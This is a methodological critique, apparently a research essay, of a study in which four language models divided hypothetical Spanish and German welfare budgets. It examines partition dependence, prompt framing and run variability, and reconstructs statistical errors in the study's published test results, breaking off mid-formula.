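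The best existing source for Spain and Germany is probably *WELFAREPRIORITIES*, a research project on what Europeans want their welfare states to put first. Its surveys covered both countries in 2020 and 2021, using an online panel with quotas for age, gender and education. The European Research Council funded the project from 2017 to 2023, and its stated central question is where scarce resources should go and whose needs should come first. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared their models only with official spending figures.

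These surveys also show why a citizens' budget is hard to use as a single standard. In *Class and social policy in the knowledge economy*, Häusermann, Pinggera and colleagues start from the finding that both the working class and the middle class strongly support generous welfare policies. They ask whether class has stopped mattering or whether researchers have misunderstood what the classes now disagree about. According to *WELFAREPRIORITIES*, the project found deep conflicts over priorities behind the broad support. People divide by class, education and cultural values over whether to favour current benefits or investment in people's future earning power, whether help should be universal or means-tested, and whether to include migrants.

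An average of these views might describe very few citizens. If a model's shares matched the average, they would still be closer to some groups' views than to others'. A researcher would learn more by comparing the model's answer with each group's views separately, to see whether it looks more like the budget of a graduate or of a manual worker.

Other surveys find more agreement on particular areas. Bremer and Bürgisser, in *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity*, conclude from two survey experiments in three European countries that citizens have clear priorities in social policy. In Germany, *Zwischen Wählerwille und Haushaltspolitik* (2026) uses a representative survey to rank 13 policy areas. It relies on best–worst scaling, in which respondents see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. Health and long-term care had broad support with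 little difference between parties, while defence and climate policy weren't among the top priorities of many voter groups. The results show the relative importance of each area but not how many euros it should get, so they could be used to test how a model ranks the areas but not what share of the budget it gives each one.

Government budgets can also differ for long periods from what citizens want. *Fiscal policy preferences, trade-offs, and support for social investment* (Bremer and Busemeyer, 2022) starts from the puzzle that social investment, such as childcare and education, is popular across Western Europe but politically difficult to carry out. A model that gave these areas more than governments do would look biased when compared with real budgets, even though its priorities might be similar to those of voters.

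Citizens' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Tax Constraints, Social Policy Preferences, and Support for Redistribution* (2018) reports experiments in a German internet panel in which mentioning taxes lowered support for the welfare state. A prompt that gives a model free use of $390 billion is closer to the version without taxes, so its results should be compared with survey answers to questions that also leave out costs.

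A proper comparison would give a model and a sample of people in Spain or Germany the same total, list and description of national problems. If the people also gave housing 9% and pensions 15%, the task itself would be the most likely cause of the gap, but if they gave pensions 40%, the models' answers would need another explanation. Few people would fill in 72 percentages, so the survey would have to use only the twelve areas, and the models would have to use the same short list.

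## How the category list and the prompt shape the shares

A shorter list could change the results. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán gave housing seven lines and pensions five. If they had given housing one line and pensions twenty, the models might have returned very different budgets, even with the same priorities. Psychologists call it partition dependence when dividing the same spending into more or fewer categories changes the allocation. It happens because people tend to give something to every option and to keep the amounts fairly even.

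### Equal division in experiments on people

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, tested this by asking graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among applicants from six income bands. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, most of them undergraduates. Participants read that the university would spend $42.6 million on aid and wrote down the percentage each band should receive. They could give a band as little as 0% or as much as 100%.

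Everyone divided aid across the same range of incomes, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of two lists of income bands. One list had five bands up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other had one band up to $75,000 and five above it. People with the first list gave 94.7% of the aid to households earning $75,000 or less, compared with 49.4% for people with the second. Fox and colleagues had found almost the same figures, 95.9% and 47.7%.

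Dividing the money equally among the bands would have given these households 83.3% with the first list and 16.7% with the second, a difference of 67 percentage points. Participants in both groups clearly preferred to help poorer families, giving the most to the poorest band and less to each successively richer one, but the list still moved the result by 45 points.

People might reasonably infer from five low-income bands that most applicants are poor, or that the university cares most about poor applicants. To test this, Xing and colleagues showed another 98 people both lists side by side and assigned each person one list by the last digit of their student number. The two groups gave 93.0% and 51.7% to the poorer households, so seeing that the bands were arbitrary made little difference.

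Grouping options under headings can also change the shares. Xing and colleagues describe another experiment by Fox and colleagues, in which people divided donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. People gave the international fund 21% on average when all five funds appeared as separate options, and 55% when the four local funds appeared under a single "local" heading. These averages are close to the 20% it would get from an equal split among five funds and the 50% it would get from an equal split between two groups. The list for Spain and Germany also had two levels, so a model that tended to divide money equally could have done so over the twelve areas, the 72 items or some mixture of the two.

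People show the same habit with their own savings. Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix* summarises research by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler on 170 American retirement plans, in which employees choose among funds their employer offers. Employees put 49% of the money in stocks in the third of plans with the fewest stock funds, where stocks made up 37% of the options, and 64% in the third with the most, where stocks made up 81%.

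Employers may offer the funds that their staff already want, which would produce the same pattern. So Benartzi and Thaler also followed one company that changed its list of funds twice. Employees put more into stocks after the company added stock funds, and again after it removed a bond fund. The effect across plans was weaker than in the financial aid experiment. When the share of stock funds on the list was 44 percentage points higher, the share of money in stocks was only 15 points higher.

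Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, used a task closer to a national budget, asking 165 Americans how the country's wealth should ideally be divided among five groups. People gave the richest fifth of the population 27% of the wealth when it was one group and 48% when it was split into three. In a further experiment, participants could see how wealth was actually split between the richer and poorer halves of the country. Those who saw the richer half divided into five groups still gave it 73%, while those who saw it divided into two gave it 66%. Including a country's current budget in a prompt might therefore improve the task in other ways, but it may not remove the influence of the category list.

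Partition dependence isn't universal, however. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the 2005 experiments with 607 Americans recruited online. The financial aid effect was still large, but it fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.1, and a second effect fell from 1.3 to 0.4. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three experiments where people chose sweets from bowls. The original researchers also reported that people with relevant expertise were less affected, but Li couldn't confirm this. Telling a model that it is a public policy expert may therefore do little to reduce partition dependence, even if the model answers as a human expert would.

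### Related tests on language models

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could have picked up the same habit. But it produces answers through a different process than people do, and tests on other kinds of tasks have had mixed results.

The closest parallel is a study of how models weigh evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave six models documents to use in answering a question and changed how the documents were grouped. Splitting material that belonged together into several records raised its measured influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the content stayed the same. Merging records that should have stayed separate lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. If models treat spending categories similarly, seven housing lines would attract more money than one line covering the same programmes.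 Budgeting is a different task, though, and grouping might affect models less there.

Another test suggests that splitting a possibility into parts could inflate the total in one model and shrink it in another. In an experiment in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), researchers asked models separately how likely each of three labels was to apply to an item. Only one label could be right, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 1.14 on average in Jev, a model designed to make decisions of this kind, and to only 0.71 in the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's result resembles a known pattern in human judgement. The shares in a budget task must add up to 100%, so either tendency would move money between areas.

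Models don't always divide money equally, either. *One Size Fits None* (2026) had four models build investment portfolios from 20 products and measured concentration by summing the squares of the products' shares, which gives 0.05 for an even split and 1 if all the money goes into one product. The portfolios were moderately spread out but more concentrated than an even split. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), by contrast, nearly all the models split money equally when they divided it openly among individual claimants. How evenly models divide money evidently depends on the task, so neither result can be carried over to a list of 72 public programmes.

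The order of the list may matter as well as its length. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models increasingly chose options near the top of a list as the list grew. This continued when the researchers reversed the numbering but kept the options in place, so the models weren't just choosing low numbers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested lists of 2 to 20 options and found that shuffling changed a decision model's answer more often on longer lists. The order mostly affected which of the model's few highest-ranked options it chose.

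These experiments required a single choice, and a model that can give money to every item might be less sensitive to order. Still, the published shares are partly consistent with an order effect. Health, housing and employment come second, third and fourth in the paper's list of areas, and migration comes last. Health and employment received more than an equal share per item, while migration received much less. But pensions, which come seventh, received the most per item, and the order in the prompt is unknown.

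### What an even split would give

If a program with no priorities divided the budget equally among all 72 items, an area with n items would receive n/72 of the money. To help judge the list's possible influence, the table compares this even-split baseline with the published averages for Spain, again assuming that the single averages for health, employment and family are Spanish. The comparison is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

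| Area | Items | Even split (%) | Four-model average (%) | Average relative to even split | Average per item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 11 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 1.2 times | 1.7 |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 1.2 times | 1.6 |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 0.9 times | 1.2 |
| Children and family | 6 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.7 times | 1.0 |
| Pensions | 5 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 2.2 times | 3.1 |
| Migration | 5 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 times | 0.4 |

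Dividing the money equally among the twelve areas instead gives each 8.3%. The models' 8.7% for housing lies between the two baselines, so it can be explained without any special concern for housing. GPT-4o's 7.9% for pensions in Spain also lies between them.

An even split would also reproduce the direction of every gap that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report between the models and real budgets. It would give less than real budgets do to pensions, health and family, and more to housing and employment. Its housing share would be 4.9 times the reference share, compared with 4.4 times for the models.

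The models' budgets are also closer to an even split than to the reference. Across the five areas with reference figures, with each budget rescaled to total 100%, the models' shares differ from an even split by a total of about 25 percentage points and from the reference by about 49. Much of what looks like a shared social policy could therefore come from the shared category list.

The choice of baseline also reverses one of the main findings. On average, the models give pensions a smaller share than real budgets do, but that share exceeds an even split by more than in any other area with a published average. Claude's 25.6% for pensions in Spain is 3.7 times the even share. Migration is the clearest case in the other direction, with an average less than a third of the even share in Spain and about half of it in Germany. Even Grok's 4.8% in Germany is below the even share.

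The ranking of priorities depends on whether money is totalled by area or averaged per budget line. The average model gives health the most money in total, followed by pensions, but it gives pensions much more per line, because health had eleven lines and pensions only five. Neither ranking is obviously the right one. Someone who wants to know how much money goes to health needs the total, but a researcher who wants to know what a model favoured has to consider how many lines each area had.

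### What the baseline can't prove

A share close to the baseline doesn't show that the model divided money equally, because a model that took the housing shortage into account could also give housing about 9%. The average may also hide large differences, since the four models' Spanish housing shares differed significantly. GPT-4o didn't divide its whole Spanish budget evenly, since its average health item received about four times as much as its average justice item.

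Xing and colleagues describe an allocation as usually being a compromise between a person's own preferences and a tendency to divide equally. In its simplest form, this gives

s = (1 − w)p + w(n/N),

where s is the share an area receives, p is the share it would get from preferences alone, n/N is its fraction of the listed items, and w is the weight on equal division. A single list gives one observed share and leaves two unknowns, p and w. GPT-4o's 7.9% for pensions could come from a preferred share of 7.9% with no equal division at all. It could also come from a preferred share of 40%, close to real spending, with a 97% weight on equal division. These would be completely different priorities, and the experiment can't tell them apart.

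The formula is only an illustration. It could fit both groups at Wesleyan only if the preferred share for poorer households were about 119%, which is impossible, so people must combine the two influences in some other way. But the same problem arises in any account with both influences when there is only one list.

The list also isn't neutral. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán may have given health eleven items because health care is large and varied. If so, the even split partly reflects their judgement of its importance. Equal amounts can also be a strange definition of having no priorities, because some services cost far more than others. The low share for migration could reflect how many people need those services, or answers that stopped before the end of the list.

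A model might also divide money evenly to express indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a comparable pattern in choices between two outcomes. GPT-4o, for example, chose whichever option came first when the options were $3,000 and a car. The paper suggests that some models always choose the first option, or always the second, when they have no clear preference. Averaging the answers over both orders gave a more accurate picture of the models' preferences. If equal shares for housing items had a similar cause, they would show that the model has no priorities within housing, not that it prioritizes housing.

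### The problems named in the prompt

The problems listed in each prompt could also have influenced the shares. Both prompts named housing, and the Spanish one named youth unemployment. Housing and employment are the two areas to which the models gave much more than governments do.

Small additions to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's choices. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave models tables of options and found that the models were highly sensitive to default choices, suggestions and highlighted information. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but didn't remove this sensitivity. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a study of preselected options, concludes that testing a model alone isn't enough when the wording and presentation of a choice can determine the model's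 answer. A budget prompt that names a housing crisis gives a much stronger cue than a highlighted cell in a table.

A prompt's effect on the shares probably depends more on the situation it describes than on its exact wording. In May 2026, one internet user asked ten versions of popular chat models where they would give some spare money, and nine ranked global health charities first or second. People who tried it in French and Spanish, or through an API, got similar answers. But the pattern disappeared when someone wrote to Gemini as a parent who had just taken a child to hospital and wanted to help others. These tests were informal and produced few answers, and some accounts may have had personal settings. But they suggest that removing a housing crisis from a budget prompt could change the shares more than rewording the request.

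The published shares don't show how strong this effect was. Housing received slightly less than an equal share per item, even though both prompts listed it among the country's problems. Naming it may have made no difference, or the models might otherwise have given housing 4%. Both prompts also mentioned ageing, which may partly explain why the pension share was high relative to the baseline.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that concrete problems mentioned in the prompt, the shortage of skilled workers and the energy transition, brought the models closer together on education and employment in Germany. But the energy transition fits better under the environment, where the models still differed significantly. Their explanation remains a guess without results from a prompt that omits these problems.

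### Comparing the two countries

The experiment varies only between the Spanish and German prompts. Claude responded most strongly, reversing the order of pensions and health. Grok raised migration from 3.4% with the Spanish prompt to 4.8% with the German one, which fits the German prompt's mention of refugees. The paper plots eight of the twelve areas for each model and reports that the profiles of GPT-4o and DeepSeek were almost identical in the two countries.

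GPT-4o's pension share hardly moved, which is consistent with this. But DeepSeek's fell by 2.7 percentage points, more than Grok's migration share rose, and Grok's pension share seems to have risen by about 3.5 points. The same change of prompt was therefore followed by a lower pension share in Claude and DeepSeek and a higher one in Grok.

The researchers attribute Claude's reversal to the listed problems, but several things changed at once:

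| Part of the prompt | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Country name | Spain | Germany |
| Total budget | $390 billion | $1.20 trillion |
| Share of gross domestic product | about 26% | about 28% |
| Problems in both prompts | ageing, housing | ageing, housing |
| Other problems | youth unemployment, long-term care, regional inequality, rural depopulation | refugees, energy transition, east–west divide |

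Claude could have responded to any of these. It may have learned from its training text that Spain spends more on pensions relative to health than Germany does, so the country's name alone might have been enough to change its answers. The size of the budget seems a less likely cause, but if Claude treats certain programmes as costing a fixed amount, it could give them a smaller percentage of a larger total. Claude's German answers also varied much more than its Spanish ones, so part of the difference could be chance.

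Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used the same 72 items in the prompts for both countries, named housing and ageing as problems in both, and gave the model the same role. They take the similar pattern in both countries as confirmation that the models have a systemic bias, but these shared features would produce similar budgets even if a different list would have produced a different pattern. The same applies to the similarity between the four models, which all received the same prompts.

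### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test how the prompt affects the shares by changing one part of it at a time. They could start with several versions of the category list that cover exactly the same spending. For example, one version could merge the seven housing items into one and split the five pension items into twenty, and another could split the housing items and merge the pension items. A third could list only the twelve areas.

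| Version of the list | Housing lines | Pension lines | All lines | Even split, housing (%) | Even split, pensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 5 | 72 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| Housing merged, pensions split | 1 | 20 | 81 | 1.2 | 24.7 |
| Housing split, pensions merged | 20 | 1 | 81 | 24.7 | 1.2 |
| Areas only | 1 | 1 | 12 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

A model with fixed priorities would give housing the same total share in every version. A model that divided money equally among the lines would match the even-split columns, and housing's share would change by 23.5 percentage points between the second and third versions. Dividing the observed change by 23.5 measures how much the list matters, from 0 for no effect to 1 for equal division. The same calculation for the financial aid experiment at Wesleyan gives about 0.7.

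The merged line would have to name all seven housing programmes, because the word "housing" alone might suggest a smaller area of spending. Every prompt should leave enough room for a complete answer. Otherwise, answers to the longer lists could be cut off before the last items, which would look like an effect of the categories. The researchers could avoid this by not asking for written justifications in any version, though that might itself change the shares.

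Researchers should shuffle the list in each run and record the order. If housing received more when it came early, averaging over many orders would remove most of that advantage from the comparison. Shuffling single items across areas in some runs would also be useful, because an item's neighbours may affect how a model treats it. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that five models changed between 11% and 22% of their decisions about harmful content and grading when other items appeared beside the ones they were judging. Star ratings, which leave less room for doubt, changed by less than 4%.

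To separate such effects from ordinary instability, *Judged in Company* also compared regrouping with changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instruction, which altered at most 8.4% of the decisions on harm and grading. A budget experiment needs the same kind of control. If rephrasing the request alone moved housing's share by two points, a two-point change after merging the housing lines would be little evidence that the merge had an effect.

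To separate the effect of naming a country from the effect of listing its problems, researchers could write eight prompts covering every combination of two country names, two budget totals and two lists of problems. If Claude put pensions first whenever the prompt named Spain, whatever problems it listed, that would suggest Claude was drawing on knowledge about the country. If it put pensions first whenever the prompt mentioned long-term care, even for Germany, the listed problem would be the better explanation. The problems should be plausible for both countries. A divide between east and west, for example, fits Germany but not Spain, so including it would make the results harder to interpret.

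The experiment also needs a version with no listed problems, which would be the most direct test of the housing result. Adding one problem at a time could show how much each mention changes the shares. Each of the four lists would be used with the eight combinations and with eight versions that mention no problems (two names, two totals and two wordings of the request), for a total of 64 prompts. Running each prompt six times with four models would produce 1,536 answers, compared with 48 in the original experiment. A smaller study could test the lists with only one country description and still answer the main question about partition dependence.

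A study could vary role and language separately by giving the model the role of a public policy expert, the role of a finance minister or no role, and by writing the same request in English, Spanish and German. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also propose changing the language of the prompt, adding OECD figures and including explicit budget constraints. They argue that a bias that persisted with better-informed prompts would more likely be structural. That is reasonable, but such prompts should be tried with more than one category list, because people in the wealth experiments remained sensitive to the categories even when they were shown the real figures.

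Researchers could also change the unit of the answer. Bogard and colleagues found that when they described wealth as an average per percentile of the population, how they divided the population no longer had a significant effect on judgements of fairness. A researcher could similarly state how many people each programme serves and ask the model for spending per person. The model wouldn't have to fill in a percentage for every line, and software could calculate the totals. If they exceeded the budget, the model would have to make cuts, which might reveal more about its priorities than the original list of shares.

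## Differences between models and between repeated answers

A difference between two prompts or two models means little unless it is larger than the differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán ran each prompt six times with each model, which gives some idea of how much repeated answers vary. They report the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far the runs typically lie from their average. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper's text.

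| Model, area and country | Average (%) | SD (points) | Lowest and highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pensions, Spain | 25.6 | 0.76 | 24 and 26 |
| Claude, pensions, Germany | 19.7 | 3.78 | 15 and 26 |
| DeepSeek, pensions, Spain | 16.4 | 2.75 | 12 and 20 |
| GPT-4o, pensions, Spain | 7.9 | 2.35 | – |
| Grok, pensions, Germany | 14.8 | 0.45 | – |
| DeepSeek, health, Spain | – | 5.71 | 7 and 24 |
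| Claude, justice, Spain | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.9 and 1.3 |
| Grok, social inclusion, Germany | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5 and 5 |

Two officials who sent DeepSeek the same Spanish prompt could have received health shares of 7% and 24%, a difference of about $66 billion. DeepSeek's average health share is also uncertain because it comes from only six runs, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends about six percentage points on either side of it.

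A model's answers can also be consistent for one country and vary widely for the other. Claude's pension share varied less than any other model's in Spain, but it varied so much in Germany that its highest German share matched its Spanish shares. Grok's pension share varied the least in Germany.

Small shares tend to have small standard deviations, which can make them look more stable than they are. The researchers identify Claude's justice share as the least variable result for Spain, but a share of about 1% has little room to vary. Its standard deviation was 14% of its average, compared with 3% for Claude's Spanish pension share.

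### Stable answers and stable priorities

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that consistent results, such as Claude's for pensions in Spain and Grok's for social inclusion in Germany, show stable preferences rather than random output. But consistency can have other causes. For example, social inclusion has four items, and if Grok gave them 2%, 1%, 1% and 1% in every run, the total would always be 5.00%. That could reflect a tendency to write round numbers more than a firm judgement that social inclusion should get 5% of the budget.

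Lowering the temperature setting can also make almost any model more consistent without changing its priorities. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between two defensible courses of action in 225 short scenarios, usually 30 times each at a temperature of zero, and the repeated answers hardly varied. Didenko and colleagues point out that reproducible output doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

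All six runs also used the same prompt. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies an old warning from research on language, about the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, to tests of language models. In the original thought experiment, one researcher wants to show that people handle nouns better than verbs and another wants to show the opposite, when there is no difference. If each tests many people on a single set of words, both could find a statistically significant result that holds only for the words they chose. Similarly, thousands of runs could show how Claude answers one budget prompt but not how it would answer a reworded one.

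Adding runs therefore tends to help less than adding prompts. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well scores would carry over to other versions of a test. Increasing the runs from 1 to 20 raised the estimate only from 0.347 to 0.365.

When they changed the role, topic, language or temperature in their own tests, some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Claude's lead on pensions may therefore carry over to other prompts better than its exact share of 25.6%. This is only a reasonable guess, though, because choosing between two options is much simpler than dividing a budget.

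### How the significance tests work

To check whether the four models really differed, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán applied the Kruskal–Wallis test to eleven areas in each country. The test uses only the order of the answers. For pensions in Spain, for example, it ranks all 24 answers from 1 (the smallest pension share) to 24 (the largest). If the models behave alike, each model's six answers should be spread across the ranking, with an average rank near 12.5. If one model's answers are mostly near the top or bottom, its average rank will be much higher or lower.

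The statistic H measures how far apart the models' ranks are:

H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ(R<sub>i</sub>²/n<sub>i</sub>) − 3(N + 1),

where N is the total number of answers, n<sub>i</sub> is the number from model i, and R<sub>i</sub> is the sum of that model's ranks. If four models behave alike, H exceeds about 7.8 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of getting an H at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

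A significant H shows that at least one model differs from another but not which one. The researchers therefore used the Mann–Whitney test to compare the models two at a time. The test pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first model's share is larger, with a tie counting as half. Two models with six answers each make 36 pairs, so U should be near 18 if they behave alike and 0 or 36 if their answers don't overlap.

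Four models form six pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that the models in at least one pair will appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons.

The researchers report significant differences between the models in all eleven areas in Spain and nine of the eleven in Germany, although they give ten for Spain when discussing their hypotheses. They conclude that the models have structurally different preferences about how to divide money.

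### Impossible test results

Some of the published Kruskal-Wallis H statistics are too large to have come from six answers per model. H is largest when the four models' answers don't overlap. The rank sums are then 21, 57, 93 and 129, which gives H = 21.6 before any correction for ties. If each model also gives the same answer six times, the standard correction raises H to 23, the highest value possible with these 24 answers.

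Six of the 22 published H values exceed the maximum of 23. In Spain, H was 49.5 for justice, 35.9 for housing, 33.6 for migration, 30.9 for community life and 27.2 for social inclusion. In Germany, it was 23.7 for community life. All four published U values also exceed their maximum of 36. Combining the two countries' answers wouldn't explain this, because it would raise the maximum to only 47 for H and 144 for U.

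The researchers most likely counted every sub-category as a separate observation. Pensions have five sub-categories, so six runs would produce 30 figures per model, and U could be as high as 30 × 30 = 900. Justice has four, which would give 24 figures per model.

| Comparison in Spain | Published U | Maximum with six totals per model | Maximum with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions, Claude and GPT-4o | 555 | 36 | 900 |
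| Pensions, Claude and DeepSeek | 628 | 36 | 900 |
| Justice, Claude and GPT-4o | 68 | 36 | 576 |
| Justice, GPT-4o and Grok | 100 | 36 | 576 |

The paper doesn't describe its data in enough detail to confirm this inference from the published numbers, but the p-values support it. With 30 pension figures for each model, a U of 628 gives a p-value of about 0.009, close to the published 0.008.

The published p-value for the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o is 0.017, but a U of 555 with 30 figures for each model would give 0.12. With only 27 figures for GPT-4o, the p-value comes to 0.017. A count of 27 would also explain the earlier mismatch between GPT-4o's pension total and its average per item, which implied about 4.4 items per run, since 27 figures over six runs is 4.5 per run. GPT-4o therefore probably left out three of its 30 pension items, or they were lost later. This evidence is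 indirect, but it comes from two separate parts of the paper.

If this reconstruction is right, the published p-values for pensions are also uncorrected. The Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value for the difference between Claude and GPT-4o by six, from 0.017 to 0.10, so the difference would not be significant even though Claude gave pensions more than three times as much.

The paper also states that Claude gave more to justice than GPT-4o did, but this probably has the two models reversed. Its own averages are about 0.3% per item for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-4o, and a U of 68 out of 576 is what one would expect if Claude's figures were usually smaller.

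### Why items are not independent answers

Statisticians call this kind of error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with an experiment on ten rats, each tested on three days. A researcher who treats the 30 measurements as if they came from 30 rats gets a p-value of 0.045 and reports a significant effect. The correct analysis, based on ten rats, gives 0.069. Measuring the same rat again mostly adds information about that rat rather than about rats in general.

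According to Lazic, treating measurements within a group as independent when they have even a modest correlation of 0.30 can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 37% in a comparison of two groups of ten. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, found this mistake in 46% of a random sample of animal experiments that treated parents and studied their offspring.

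In the budget experiment, each run is a single answer, and its 72 figures depend on one another because the total is fixed. A model may also write nearly the same numbers in each run, in which case 24 justice figures contain little more information than four.

Counting items separately can also hide a real difference between models. The five pension items probably receive very different amounts, because one of them may cover most ordinary pensions. Claude's smallest pension items may then rank below GPT-4o's largest one, even if Claude's pension total is higher in every run. This would explain why the large gap between Claude and GPT-4o produced a weak result. The published p-values are therefore unreliable and could be too low or too high, including those for the sixteen H values below the maximum.

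To avoid this error, a researcher should add up the items in each area before running the test, which leaves six pension totals per model. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) similarly recommends averaging repeated responses when the conclusion is about the group they belong to. Lazic recommends publishing test statistics partly so that readers can detect this error, and Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán published theirs.

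The right unit of analysis also depends on the research question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that separate answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model but aren't equivalent to answers from different people. Six runs can therefore show that Claude and DeepSeek answer this prompt differently. A researcher needs a sample of prompts to generalise to other prompts, and a sample of models from each country to generalise to Chinese and American models.

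### Differences that survive the check

Some of the differences are clear without the published tests. All six of Claude's Spanish runs gave pensions between 24% and 26%, while DeepSeek's six gave between 12% and 20%, so Claude's share was larger in all 36 pairings of a Claude run with a DeepSeek run. There are 924 ways to divide twelve answers into two groups of six, and only two put the six largest shares in one group, so the exact p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. Correcting for the six pairs of models raises it to 0.013.

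Claude's Spanish pension runs can't overlap with GPT-4o's either. GPT-4o's six runs average 7.9 with an SD of 2.35, so none of them can be above about 13.2, which is far below Claude's lowest run. A few missing pension items in GPT-4o's answers would hardly change this.

Six runs are too few to show much more than this. Testing every pair of models in eleven areas takes 66 comparisons per country, and even if two models' runs didn't overlap at all, the corrected p-value would be 0.14. For the other areas, the paper's text gives too few individual runs to check for overlap. The differences may well be real, but checking that would require repeating the tests with area totals.

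### Whether Claude and DeepSeek are most alike

The researchers claim that Claude and DeepSeek are the most similar pair, even though one is American and the other Chinese. They base this on Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect upward line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Across the 72 items, the average budgets of Claude and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.99 in Spain and 0.97 in Germany. GPT-4o's correlation in Spain was 0.80 with Claude and 0.76 with DeepSeek.

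From this they conclude that the models differ mainly in how concentrated their budgets are, with Claude and DeepSeek favouring a few areas and GPT-4o spreading its money more evenly. But r can't measure concentration. If one model divides a budget 50, 30 and 20, and another moves halfway from there towards an even split (41.7, 31.7 and 26.7), the second budget is more even, but the correlation between the two is exactly 1.

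The same is true of any mixture of a budget and an even split across its items, as in the earlier formula for equal division, unless the even split gets all the weight. So if GPT-4o had only produced a more evenly spread version of Claude's budget, their correlation would have been 1. The value of 0.80 means that the two models differed in which items they favoured over others, apart from any difference in how evenly they spread the money.

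A few large items can also have a large effect on the correlation between two models' budgets. Suppose both models give one pension item 15% of the budget. The other 71 items average 1.2%, with an SD of 0.8 points, and their shares are unrelated between the two models. The correlation across all 72 items is still about 0.8, although the models agree only on the pension item.

The correlation also stays the same if every figure in one budget is multiplied by the same number. DeepSeek's low Spanish shares were already hard to reconcile with a total of 100%. If it had made up the difference by giving much more than Claude to a few areas, the correlation between the two budgets would probably have been lower than 0.99. The low shares and the high correlation make more sense if DeepSeek's budget was roughly a scaled-down copy of Claude's that added up to well under 100%.

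If DeepSeek's answers were incomplete, rescaling its shares to 100% would bring the two budgets closer together, and the researchers would be right that they are similar. But rescaling would also remove much of the seemingly clear pension gap between Claude and DeepSeek. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o seems more reliable.

### Better measures of distance and concentration

Several other measures would describe the budgets better. The simplest is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two budgets:

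TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|.

The distance between two budgets is the percentage of the money that would have to move to turn one into the other. Turning a budget of 50, 30 and 20 percent into one of 41.7, 31.7 and 26.7 percent means moving 8.3 percent of the money from the first item to the other two, so the distance is 8.3 points.

If two budgets both add up to 100%, the total distance between them is at least as large as their gap in any one area, because differences in other areas must offset that gap. Taking the published Spanish shares at face value, Claude and DeepSeek are therefore at least 9.2 points apart, or about $36 billion, despite their correlation of 0.99. Claude and GPT-4o are at least 17.7 points apart, or $69 billion. On pensions alone, DeepSeek was closer to Grok than to Claude in both countries.

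A separate measure, the Herfindahl index, shows how concentrated a budget is. It is the sum of the squared shares, Σp<sub>i</sub>², with each share written as a fraction. The index is 0.38 for the budget of 50, 30 and 20 and 0.345 for the flatter one, while an even split among three categories gives 0.333. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally funded categories that would produce the same index, which is 2.6 for the first budget and 2.9 for the second.

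Entropy, −Σp<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>, is highest for an even split, where the Herfindahl index is lowest. It is 1.03 for the first budget, 1.08 for the second and 1.10 for an even split. Small shares affect entropy more than they affect the Herfindahl index.

The published figures aren't enough to calculate either index for the four models, but the combined share of pensions and health gives a rough measure of concentration. In Spain, it was 48% for Claude and about 27% for GPT-4o, which supports the claim that Claude concentrates its spending more. DeepSeek's health share can't have averaged more than about 20%, given its range and standard deviation, so its combined share was at most about 36%. Unless its answers need rescaling, DeepSeek seems to fall between the two rather than close to Claude.

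Aitchison's log-ratio distance compares budgets by ratios instead of by percentage points:

d(p, q) = √Σ[ln(p<sub>i</sub>/g(p)) − ln(q<sub>i</sub>/g(q))]²,

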